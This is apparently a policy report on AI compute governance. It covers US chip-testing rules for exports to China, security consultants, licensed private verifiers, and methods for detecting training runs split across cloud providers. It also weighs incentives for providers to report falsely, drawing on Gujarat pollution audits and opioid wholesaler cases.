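The US rule on chip testing sets stricter conditions for independence but covers a much narrower question. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that are sold commercially in the United States and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

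One condition is that a third-party laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The exporter chooses the laboratory and gives BIS its name and address. The laboratory must:

- have its headquarters in the United States, and not be under the control of a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China;
- carry out the tests in the United States;
- have no financial stake in any party to the sale, and gain nothing from it except its testing fees;
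- have the expertise to confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its connections to other chips.

The location requirement means that chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States before they go to China. There they are subject to a 25 per cent tariff that President Trump imposed on such chips in the same week, so the testing rule helps raise revenue as well as check specifications.

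The laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip, and BIS sets no minimum sample size. Testing one chip may be enough to show that an exporter has misdescribed the whole product. Hidden substitutes are harder to find. As with inspections under a chip registry, the laboratory would need to test about 300 chips to be fairly sure of catching substitutes that made up 1 per cent of a shipment. The laboratory provisions don't require anyone to seal the shipment after the test, so an exporter could also substitute chips later.

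To confirm a chip's TPP, the laboratory has to measure its speed and establish how many processing units it has, how fast they can run, and whether the buyer could remove any limit set in software. A speed test alone could understate a powerful chip's TPP if the software running on it is inefficient.

If the chips pass, the laboratory sends its certification to the exporter, which submits it to BIS. A laboratory that repeatedly finds problems may lose business to a less strict competitor, but BIS can disqualify any laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using a disqualified laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they name a replacement. BIS does not approve laboratories in advance, so the role is closer to a profession with entry rules than to a licensed one. The rule sets no specific fine for a mistaken certificate, though general US penalties for false statements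 in export documents may apply.

### What the test leaves out

The laboratory's findings don't show how the chips will be used in China, since an H200 that passes can train either a shopping assistant or a military model. BIS relies on the exporter to guard against military use. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for a military purpose and that military users will have no remote access to them. It must also describe the security and KYC checks at the receiving data centre, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries. Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer.

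The independent check therefore covers the facts that are easiest to establish. Nvidia publishes the H200's main specifications, and thousands of customers can measure the chip themselves. A laboratory would be more useful if a company altered a chip for the Chinese market and described the changes incorrectly. BIS seems to have anticipated this, because applicants must explain any change to a model's specification since its launch. But most known smuggling cases involved false statements about buyers and destinations, which a laboratory cannot check.

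The exporter must also show that its total exports of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States, measured by TPP. Checking this limit would require examining sales records, which is outside the laboratory's job. BIS promises to confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications itself, by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

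BIS expected the policy to produce about 100 more licence applications a year, but there is little public evidence of how it has worked. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers. The company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow them in. This shows that BIS had issued licences, but not that a laboratory had tested any chips or that any had left the country. US law keeps licence applications confidential, and BIS does not have to publish certificates or the names of laboratories, so a test could take place without anyone outside the transaction and the government knowing.

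### The security consultant at KAUST

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia runs Shaheen III, a supercomputer with a large section of American AI chips. The university has its own export compliance staff, as its job advertisement for an *Export Compliance Coordinator* shows. The US Commerce Department has also approved a "third-party security consultant" for that section of the machine.

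The best public description of this role is *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. It recommends making such oversight a permanent part of the rules for large AI exports. The firm discloses that it holds the KAUST position and that members of its team, while at another firm, helped design the security arrangements for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Alvarez & Marsal therefore stands to gain from the policy it recommends, and it asks readers to take this into account.

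A security consultant can follow the chips after delivery, which a laboratory cannot. Alvarez & Marsal want the consultant to check who can use the machine, whether all the hardware is still there, what work each project does and whether trained models leave the site. In their design, operators keep an inventory by serial number, investigate who owns the companies involved, and approve users for particular projects instead of giving them general access. KAUST has had a committee reviewing its research computing since 2009, and adapted it to screen for prohibited uses. The consultant would monitor these controls continuously and report to the licensing authority.

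BIS negotiated KAUST's licence conditions individually and has not published them, so outsiders can't tell how much of this design the consultant checks there. The same problem exists elsewhere in the Gulf. The Commerce Department made its authorisation of Nvidia Blackwell chip exports to G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggests publicising these requirements to give later applicants a clearer path.

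Alvarez & Marsal present KAUST and G42 as proof that the approach is already working. They note that KAUST's machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026 and met its deadlines, and that G42 produced capable language models. These results make it less likely that strict security ruins performance, but they provide little evidence about whether the controls prevent misuse. To judge that, one would want to know how many users the operators rejected, what the inspections found and whether anyone tried to get around the controls. The firm cautions that both projects had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state and years of planning.

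Even a consultant with full access would struggle to establish how people use the chips, a problem Alvarez & Marsal describe as only partly solved. Reading users' inputs and outputs may conflict with confidentiality and with data laws in Europe and the Gulf. Measuring chip activity is less intrusive but reveals less. Like a data-centre operator, the consultant may also be unable to see whom an approved customer is working for.

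### Who would check the consultants

Alvarez & Marsal leave several parts of the security consultant's role for others to design. These consultants have no general accreditation, so it is unclear what qualifications or performance the government should demand. Alvarez & Marsal also do not settle how to control conflicts of interest, how to stop a few firms from dominating the market, or how to divide liability among the consultant, the operator, the equipment suppliers and the host government. If a consultant missed 500 stolen chips, the operator could lose its licence, but it is uncertain what the consultant would owe anyone.

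The firm's proposal would involve independent verifiers from the design of a project through its operation, which creates a conflict of interest. A consultant who has recommended a security system may be slow to report that it doesn't work. American law bars a listed company's financial auditor from designing the accounting systems it will audit, and a similar separation here would deal with this problem. It would also require more specialists, and Alvarez & Marsal already regard the shortage of people who understand export law, AI security and cloud systems as the main limit on expansion.

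The paper estimates that a large project starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months to put the whole arrangement in place and run its first verified work at scale. This would cost a single-digit percentage of the project's total, or between $10 million and $90 million for a $1 billion project. The paper lists the outside consultant among the largest expenses, which suggests that operators would pay, though it does not identify who pays at KAUST.

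### Licensed private verifiers of developers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed giving private firms a much larger role. Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies, including Anthropic, to buy regulatory services from one of them. The government would decide what results it wanted. The private regulators would work out the detailed rules and checks, compete for customers, and lose their licences if they did not achieve those results.

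Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while private regulators could hire specialists and would have a commercial reason to invent cheaper checks. For training runs, a government might require developers to report the number of operations to within 20 per cent of the true figure. One private regulator might compare the reports with cloud bills, while another might install its own meters in the data centre. A developer could choose the cheaper service if the government had licensed both.

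AI companies might also choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark relied on the government to prevent this by measuring results and revoking regulators' licences. Results are easier to measure for self-driving cars, whose crashes can be counted, than for training-run reports, because the government can't count the runs that nobody reported. It would have to re-examine a random sample of developers itself, which would take some of the expertise it had hoped the regulators would provide. If the bad result is a rare disaster, revoking a licence afterwards would be too late.

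State legislators have proposed voluntary versions of the idea. In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Later drafts called these bodies independent verification organisations. Developers whose models were certified would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm those models caused. This protection gives developers a reason to take part, but it also makes certificates from lenient verifiers valuable. If a verifier certifies a model by mistake, people injured by it may find it harder to win compensation.

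California has established a framework for verifying independent AI auditors, which a legal summary on Mondaq describes as the first in the nation. Vetting auditors helps developers and regulators find qualified ones, but it does not by itself require any developer to hire an auditor or show one its compute records.

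## How the number of intermediaries affects what can be detected

A duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations only works if some provider can see that a run has crossed that line. Take a developer that wants to perform 2 × 10^26 operations on 38,000 H100s, which complete about 10^26 in 90 days. It trains at provider A for 63 days, copies the partly trained model to provider B for another 63, and finishes at provider C in 54:

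- provider A: 0.7 × 10^26
- provider B: 0.7 × 10^26
- provider C: 0.6 × 10^26

All three providers have measured their own part correctly, and none has to report anything. If *k* providers can host such work and each reports only work above a threshold *L*, a developer can keep any run smaller than *k* × *L* out of the reports. When *L* is 10^26 operations, that limit is 3 × 10^26 with three providers and 10^27 with ten.

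A shared register would close this gap. Each provider would enter its large jobs while they were running, including those below the reporting threshold, and the register would add up the entries for each customer. In this example, the total would pass 10^26 on about day 90, four weeks into the developer's time at provider B.

Splitting a workload to avoid a report is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could detect it fairly easily across its own data centres, but that detecting it across several companies would be much harder. They were somewhat reassured that a developer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity, let alone use them all unnoticed. Egan and Heim wanted each provider to catch customers posing as several customers, and suggested that providers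 share information to find purchases split between them.

### The method of Seferis and Fist

The most detailed plan for detecting these splits comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They worked through the possible evasions on paper. They didn't run their method on real cloud records or ask anyone to try to beat it, so their optimistic conclusion is only as good as their five assumptions:

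- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run a frontier training job.
- Providers can record the chips, duration, network traffic and power use of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers can identify their customers through KYC checks.
- Providers can share information about large jobs and their owners, either with each other or with a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

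Because of the last assumption, the method doesn't have to make a hidden run impossible. Seferis and Fist consider it enough to force the developer to take three years or more, since the model would be out of date by then.

They consider three kinds of evasion. In a sequential split, as in the example above, one provider continues the training run where another stopped. In a distributed run, clusters at several providers train copies of the same model at the same time and regularly exchange updates. A disguised run stays in one place but looks like other work. For example, the developer might send fake internet traffic to its cluster to make it resemble a chatbot service.

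Their first algorithm sorts individual jobs by comparing each job's total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines with a threshold for each. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training or if it reaches all three thresholds. Otherwise, it counts as potential training if it reaches one or two, and as something else if it reaches none.

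If the legal reporting line is 10^26, they suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations at this stage, so that the parts of a split run remain visible. About 380 H100s would perform that many operations in 90 days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If customers rented all of them in blocks of 380, the register would receive about 41,000 entries a quarter, which a database could easily hold but which would be too many for inspectors to investigate in full.

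Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can disguise a training run only by adding activity to it. Fake traffic does not reduce the number of operations the run needs, so a job above the thresholds stays above them. The method will also flag many chatbots and weather simulations. They accept this because they expect few companies to be able to afford computing on this scale, but somebody still has to work out which flagged jobs are training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that was right 98.2 per cent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the time on the hardest disguised jobs.

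The second algorithm looks for split runs. It takes one customer at a time, gathers the jobs that might be training, and goes through every possible period between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest:

1. It adds up the operations of jobs that followed one another.
2. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It adds up combinations of the two.

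The algorithm marks the customer for inspection if any of these sums reaches the legal threshold or if the number of operations per second is too high.

Seferis and Fist identify one kind of split that would defeat this method, in which clusters train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. A developer might do this with a mixture-of-experts model by training its many specialised parts, called experts, separately and joining them at the end. They estimate that better algorithms would also make the thresholds outdated by a factor of about three each year. The method also does not address people who download a powerful open model and cheaply remove its safeguards.

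Shell companies are a more ordinary problem. The second algorithm adds up jobs only if they have the same customer identifier, so a developer that rents from each provider through a different company will look like three unrelated customers. The method therefore depends heavily on the assumption about KYC.

### Why the rate of use helps

The limit on operations per second makes the scheme less dependent on matching customers. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a model of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, the limit is

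10^26 ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

or about 3,100 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. The developer in the example uses 38,000, roughly twelve times as many. Provider A would know this as soon as it signed the contract, whereas the total reaches 10^26 only after half the training is done. Shell companies wouldn't help, because each of them would still have to rent 38,000 chips.

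To stay below the limit without slowing down, the developer would have to use at least 13 providers at once. Its clusters would need to exchange updates, which would leave evidence in network traffic, and training would be less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one cluster to eight had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that trend continues, training a model of the same quality on 13 clusters would take about 1.65 times as much compute as on one.

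| What providers file | Three providers in turn, one customer name | Three providers in turn, three shell companies | Thirteen providers at once, thirteen shell companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose own total exceeds 10^26 | No report | No report | No report |
| All jobs above 10^24, in a shared register | Flag on about day 90 | Flag on about day 90, but only if ownership data link the companies | Flag on about day 90, but only if ownership data link the companies |
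| Customers using more than 3,100 H100s | Flag on day 1 | Flag on day 1 | No report |

A rate limit would flag every company that runs a large chatbot or video service, and a regulator that relied on the limit alone would miss the 13-way split. The limit works best together with the register. The regulator could use the register to add up the chips a customer was using at every provider and flag the split on the first day, if it could tell that the 13 companies belonged together.

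### What the register needs in order to match customers

To protect privacy, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers file an identifier instead of the customer's legal name. This works only if every provider uses the same identifier for the same customer. If provider A reports 0.7 × 10^26 operations for "customer 4471" and provider B reports another 0.7 × 10^26 for "customer 908", nobody can tell that the two totals belong to the same customer and should be added. An authority could issue a number to every large customer, or providers could use an existing one such as the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used in finance.

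Shell companies have different identifiers even when the same people own them, so the register also needs to record each customer's ultimate parent. Egan and Heim raised this problem in 2023 and pointed to the ownership register that the US Treasury was then setting up. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from its register, so providers would have to investigate the ownership of many American customers themselves. They would also need a common definition of control. A definition that treated all the start-ups in an investor's portfolio as one customer would produce large totals for unrelated companies.

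Resale makes matching harder. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some of its computing from neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and rents it out to its own customers. If an AI developer rented those chips from Microsoft, the neocloud's entry would name Microsoft and Microsoft's entry would name the developer. Adding up all the entries would count the chips twice, and if Microsoft filed nothing, the developer wouldn't appear in the register. Each entry would therefore have to state whether the customer was using the chips or reselling them.

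Using several providers isn't suspicious in itself. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The register would routinely show very large totals for both. Those totals would cover many models and services, so an inspector would need the developer's own records to work out how much computing went into any one model.

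The last requirement is sharing information across borders. If provider A is in Virginia, provider B in Norway and provider C in Singapore, three national registers would each hold one entry below 10^26. Seferis and Fist regard this requirement as the main obstacle, and a political one, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure. They think providers might start sharing information voluntarily before such an agreement.

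The United States lacks even the national part. As of June, cloud providers there had no binding obligation to share customer information with the government, according to CNAS (2026). The November export rule doesn't create a register that adds up one customer's use across unrelated providers.

### Training over the internet

Seferis and Fist doubted that distributed evasion would work for a frontier model, partly because the experiments they knew of had used only four servers with eight H100s each. Those experiments trained models of up to a billion parameters, and developers have since used distributed training for much larger models.

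*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants around the world trained together over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join and earn rewards for supplying computing power. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, they trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which kept the chips busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. The model scored roughly as well as Llama-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained in a data centre.

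This makes the threshold for data exchange harder to set. In conventional training, machines exchange full updates after every step. The Covenant participants exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of more than 146, which cut the data exchanged by a factor of roughly 4,400 (30 × 146). Seferis and Fist had argued that even a reduction of 1,000 times or more would leave an easily detectable amount. They proposed estimating the traffic of conventional training and setting the threshold "a few orders of magnitude" below it. A threshold 1,000 times below conventional traffic would have missed the Covenant run. A threshold 10,000 times below would have caught it, but would also have flagged more innocent customers.

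The participants also never connected to each other directly. Each uploaded its updates to a cloud storage service, and the others downloaded them from there. A provider searching for traffic between two suspicious clusters would have found each cluster communicating with a popular storage company, as many other customers do.

The regular pattern of 20 minutes of work and 70 seconds of exchange would be a better clue, and Seferis and Fist expected such patterns to reveal distributed runs. But *INTELLECT-1*, an earlier model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that developers could deliberately lengthen these intervals to obscure the pattern. It concludes that splitting a run between providers has become significantly more feasible, but that it is unclear whether anyone is likely to try.

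A simpler rule would treat any training job that sends large amounts of data outside its cluster as suspicious. This rule depends on honest developers keeping each run in one place, which they may not continue to do. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a single run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger data centres first.

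Research has also moved some way towards the case that Seferis and Fist said would defeat their method. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters by having each machine train only some of a model's experts. The machines still had to synchronise, so there was still traffic to detect, and the models were small.

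Another project hardly used cloud providers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a 40-day run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Each machine held only part of the model, and participants joined and left throughout. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as one on H100s in a data centre. A register of cloud customers would not have included most of these machines, but the run took only about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a four-thousandth of 10^26.

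The best reason to think that the channel will catch the largest runs is still their size. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models overall. The computing used for internet training was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest models overall, but Epoch AI thought it unlikely that internet projects would gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak rate.

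However, the reporting threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations, while training runs keep growing. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of the threshold, and two more years of 20-fold annual growth would more than close the gap. Epoch AI's doubts also concern small projects that rely on outside contributors, whereas a company that wanted to avoid reporting could rent chips from a dozen cloud providers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found, in a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, that such a company could cross every current reporting threshold at a higher cost, and that chip registries and rewards for whistleblowers would make this harder.

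### How many providers are big enough

The assumption that fewer than ten providers matter is more plausible by some measures than by others. Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The number of small providers has also risen. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 companies renting out AI chips in November 2025, up from 124 a year earlier. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) put neocloud revenue at $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than triple the revenue a year earlier.

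Seferis and Fist counted the companies that can host a whole frontier run, but a developer that splits its run only needs companies that can host a part. In the three-way split, each provider needs 38,000 free H100s, and few neoclouds are likely to have that many. In the 13-way split, each needs fewer than 3,100. The 29 per cent of computing power outside the five largest owners comes to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,500 blocks of 3,100. Much of it isn't for rent, and some belongs to AI developers themselves. Even so, probably far more than ten companies could supply one of the 13 parts, so a register limited to the largest clouds would miss this kind of split.

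### An illustration of inspections

So far we have assumed that every provider files honest records. If some don't, the number of intermediaries also matters because a regulator with few inspectors can check a larger share of a small group. The following model illustrates this effect with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose *k* intermediaries of equal size handle all large-scale computing. Each is dishonest with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a dishonest one hides everything its customers do. The regulator carries out *B* inspections a year at different intermediaries, and an inspection always uncovers and corrects any dishonesty. The expected share of computing that stays hidden is then

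*q* × (1 − *B*/*k*)

With *q* = 0.1 and five inspections a year, 9 per cent stays hidden if there are 50 intermediaries, 5 per cent if there are 10, and nothing if there are 5, since the regulator can inspect them all.

Without inspections, the expected hidden share is 10 per cent however many intermediaries there are, but having fewer makes the outcome less predictable. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*k*). It rises from about 4 percentage points with 50 intermediaries to 9 with 10 and 13 with 5. With five intermediaries, there is a 59 per cent chance that all are honest and nothing is hidden, and an 8 per cent chance that at least two are dishonest and 40 per cent or more is hidden. A regulator that can't afford inspections and worries mainly about one very large secret run may prefer a market with many intermediaries,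 because the result is steadier.

The model also assumes that inspecting a giant costs no more than inspecting a small firm. An intermediary in a market of 5 is ten times as big as one in a market of 50. Suppose the regulator's budget pays for five inspections in the market of 50, and the cost of an inspection grows with the intermediary's size:

| Number of intermediaries | Hidden share if the cost is fixed | If the cost grows with the square root of size | If the cost grows in proportion to size |
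|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 7.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 0% | 6.8% | 9% |

In the last column, the same budget always covers a tenth of all computing, and reducing the number of intermediaries has no benefit. Real costs probably lie in between. Random checks of chips take barely any longer at a bigger site, but reviewing customer files takes longer when there are more customers.

Real intermediaries also vary widely in size. If the regulator used its five inspections on the five companies that own 71 per cent of computing power, 29 per cent would remain unchecked, and the expected hidden share would be about 3 per cent (0.1 × 29), even with 200 smaller providers in the market. Inspecting five firms chosen at random from 200 equal ones would leave almost 10 per cent hidden. But a developer with something to hide can predict that inspectors will visit the largest companies and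 rent from the others, so the regulator would have to reserve some inspections for small providers chosen at random.

The assumption of independence may also fail, for example if several providers share an owner or collude. When it holds, the shared register gives some protection against a single dishonest provider. In the three-way split, if one provider leaves out its entry, the other two entries still add up to at least 1.3 × 10^26 operations and the register flags the customer. But a developer that finds one dishonest provider with 38,000 chips would have a better chance of avoiding detection by running the whole job there.

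## Why an intermediary might report falsely, and what keeps it honest

The inspection example treated dishonesty as random, with a one-in-ten chance for each intermediary. A real provider's honesty depends partly on money, because it may lose a customer if it reports that customer's training run.

### When silence pays

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither commit an offence nor gain most from it, but could have prevented it. The accountant of a fraudulent company is an example. He thought such liability works under four conditions:

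- Ordinary penalties do not deter the main offenders.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can stop the offence reliably, whatever the offender would prefer and whoever else it could hire.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect offences at a reasonable cost.

A cloud provider meets the last condition fairly well, since its billing records already show who is using the most computing power. The third condition is harder to meet because a developer that dislikes a strict provider can rent from another or build its own data centre.

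In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole modeled bribery among an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the worker, which it can report or hide but cannot forge. The worker will bribe the supervisor to hide the evidence, paying up to the amount that disclosure would cost the worker. To prevent this, the owner has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe.

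For a compute provider, silence pays if

*b* > *w* + *p* × *F*

where *b* is what the provider gains by staying silent, *w* is any reward for reporting, *p* is the chance that the regulator discovers the hidden run, and *F* is the penalty if it does.

A developer that rents 38,000 H100s for 90 days buys about 82 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the contract is worth $164 million, and a provider that keeps a quarter of this as profit earns $41 million. Suppose the developer will cancel if the provider reports the training run, and the regulator discovers one hidden run in ten. Without a reward for reporting, the penalty would have to exceed $410 million to deter the provider from hiding the run. A maximum fine of twice the transaction's value, as in US export law, would be only $328 million. A $10 million reward would lower the necessary penalty to $310 million.

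The provider loses much less by reporting honestly when computing power is scarce, because it can rent the chips to other customers who are waiting. But the developer can also pay the provider not to report, perhaps by accepting a higher price or a longer contract. If avoiding the report is worth $100 million to the developer, the provider could gain up to $141 million by staying silent, and the penalty would have to exceed $1.41 billion to deter this.

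The two companies may not need to falsify anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. The cloud equivalent might be a contract that bars the provider from measuring network traffic. In the model, the owner can ignore this danger if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. This condition probably holds for billing records but not for detailed measurements inside a customer's machines, so a regulator would have to specify which measurements a provider must take.

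### Providers with a stake in the developer

Heim and colleagues warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a provider and a developer are close partners or the same company, because both benefit financially if the developer makes rapid progress. Their examples in early 2024 were Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission had just begun an inquiry into such deals.

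The ties have since grown. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon and Google had already invested in Anthropic and were supplying it with computing power. If Anthropic split a training run between the three largest American clouds, every provider reporting on the run would also be an investor in Anthropic. The shared register protects against one dishonest provider partly because the others have no reason to join in, and common investments weaken that protection by giving them one.

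If a report led to a delay or an investigation that reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, Microsoft's stake would lose $1.35 billion, about 33 times the profit on the example contract. The table adds this loss to the contract profit.

| Provider's position | Gain from silence | Penalty needed if *p* is 10% | Penalty needed if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would lose the contract | $41 million | $410 million | $82 million |
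| Would lose the contract, and the developer pays $100 million for silence | $141 million | $1.41 billion | $282 million |
| Would lose the contract, and owns a $135 billion stake that would fall by 1% | $1.39 billion | $13.9 billion | $2.8 billion |

The last row overstates the temptation to report falsely if a scandal would hurt the developer more than an honest report. But at a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the scandal would have to reduce the stake's value by about ten times as much as an honest report would to cancel out the gain. Large cloud companies also have many other customers and a reputation to protect.

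A smaller provider may depend on a customer in which it owns no stake. Before selling shares to the public in 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that Microsoft had supplied 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue. A provider in that position would have a strong financial reason not to report anything that might drive away its main customer.

Companies that train models on their own chips, such as Google and Meta, have no outside provider. Even if they had to report their internal use, as Heim and colleagues proposed, the same managers would control both the data centre and the training run, so they could report falsely without bribing anyone. A regulator would have to look for evidence elsewhere. For Meta, it could compare the declared computing power with Nvidia's sales records and the data centre's electricity bills.

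Google is harder to check because it also designs many of its own AI chips, and foundries don't file quarterly reports on approved designers such as Alphabet, Google's parent company. The regulator would have to ask the foundry how many chips it made for Google.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on inspectors whose clients pay them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator, involving 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

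The existing system had reasonable safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that would typically cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

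The researchers put a randomly chosen half of the plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

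Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants under the old rules exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

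Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

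The trial cannot show which part of the package mattered most. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the trial did not test it separately. Two years may also have been too short for the auditors and the people checking them to start colluding. The results convinced Gujarat to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee.

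These results apply most directly to the laboratories that test chips bound for China. BIS lets the exporter choose the laboratory, but could assign one at random and pay it from a charge on exporters. The same method could work for security consultants. It can't work for a cloud provider's own reports, because a provider can observe a training run only by hosting it. But a regulator could randomly assign the auditor who checks the provider's records.

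Even then, the audit would be harder than in Gujarat. A second team can measure a factory's pollution again ten days later because the factory is still running, but after a training run ends, a second team would have to rely on records that the provider might have altered. The Gujarat trial could also draw on 42 audit firms in its first year. Far fewer companies could audit a cluster of 38,000 chips, and some of them probably work for AI companies already.

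### Opioid wholesalers in the United States

American opioid distribution is closer to the arrangement for compute. A wholesaler needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to ship opioids, and can lose that registration. It must report suspicious pharmacy orders to the agency and refuse to fill them, even though the pharmacies are its paying customers.

A few companies dominate the trade in prescription medicines. AmerisourceBergen's *Understanding ARCOS Data* (2019) reports that the three largest wholesalers handled 85 per cent of all prescription medicines but 44 per cent of opioids, and that six companies shipped 75 per cent of opioids. The wholesaler AmerisourceBergen published these figures to defend itself, and they show that it sold a smaller share of opioids than of other medicines. They also show that the DEA could have covered most of the opioid trade by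 watching six firms.

Regulators had few drug wholesalers to watch, but that did not ensure honest reports. *Drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders gets license revoked* (Goodman and Mustian, 2023) reports that Morris & Dickson, the fourth-largest wholesaler, shipped 12,000 unusually large opioid orders between 2014 and 2018 but filed only three reports. According to CNN's *Justice Department sues pharmaceutical company* (2022), the Justice Department sued AmerisourceBergen in December 2022, alleging that it had failed to report hundreds of thousands of suspicious orders and had changed its monitoring system to flag fewer of them. The company replied that the government had picked five pharmacies out of tens of thousands, and that the company had dropped four of them as customers before the DEA acted.

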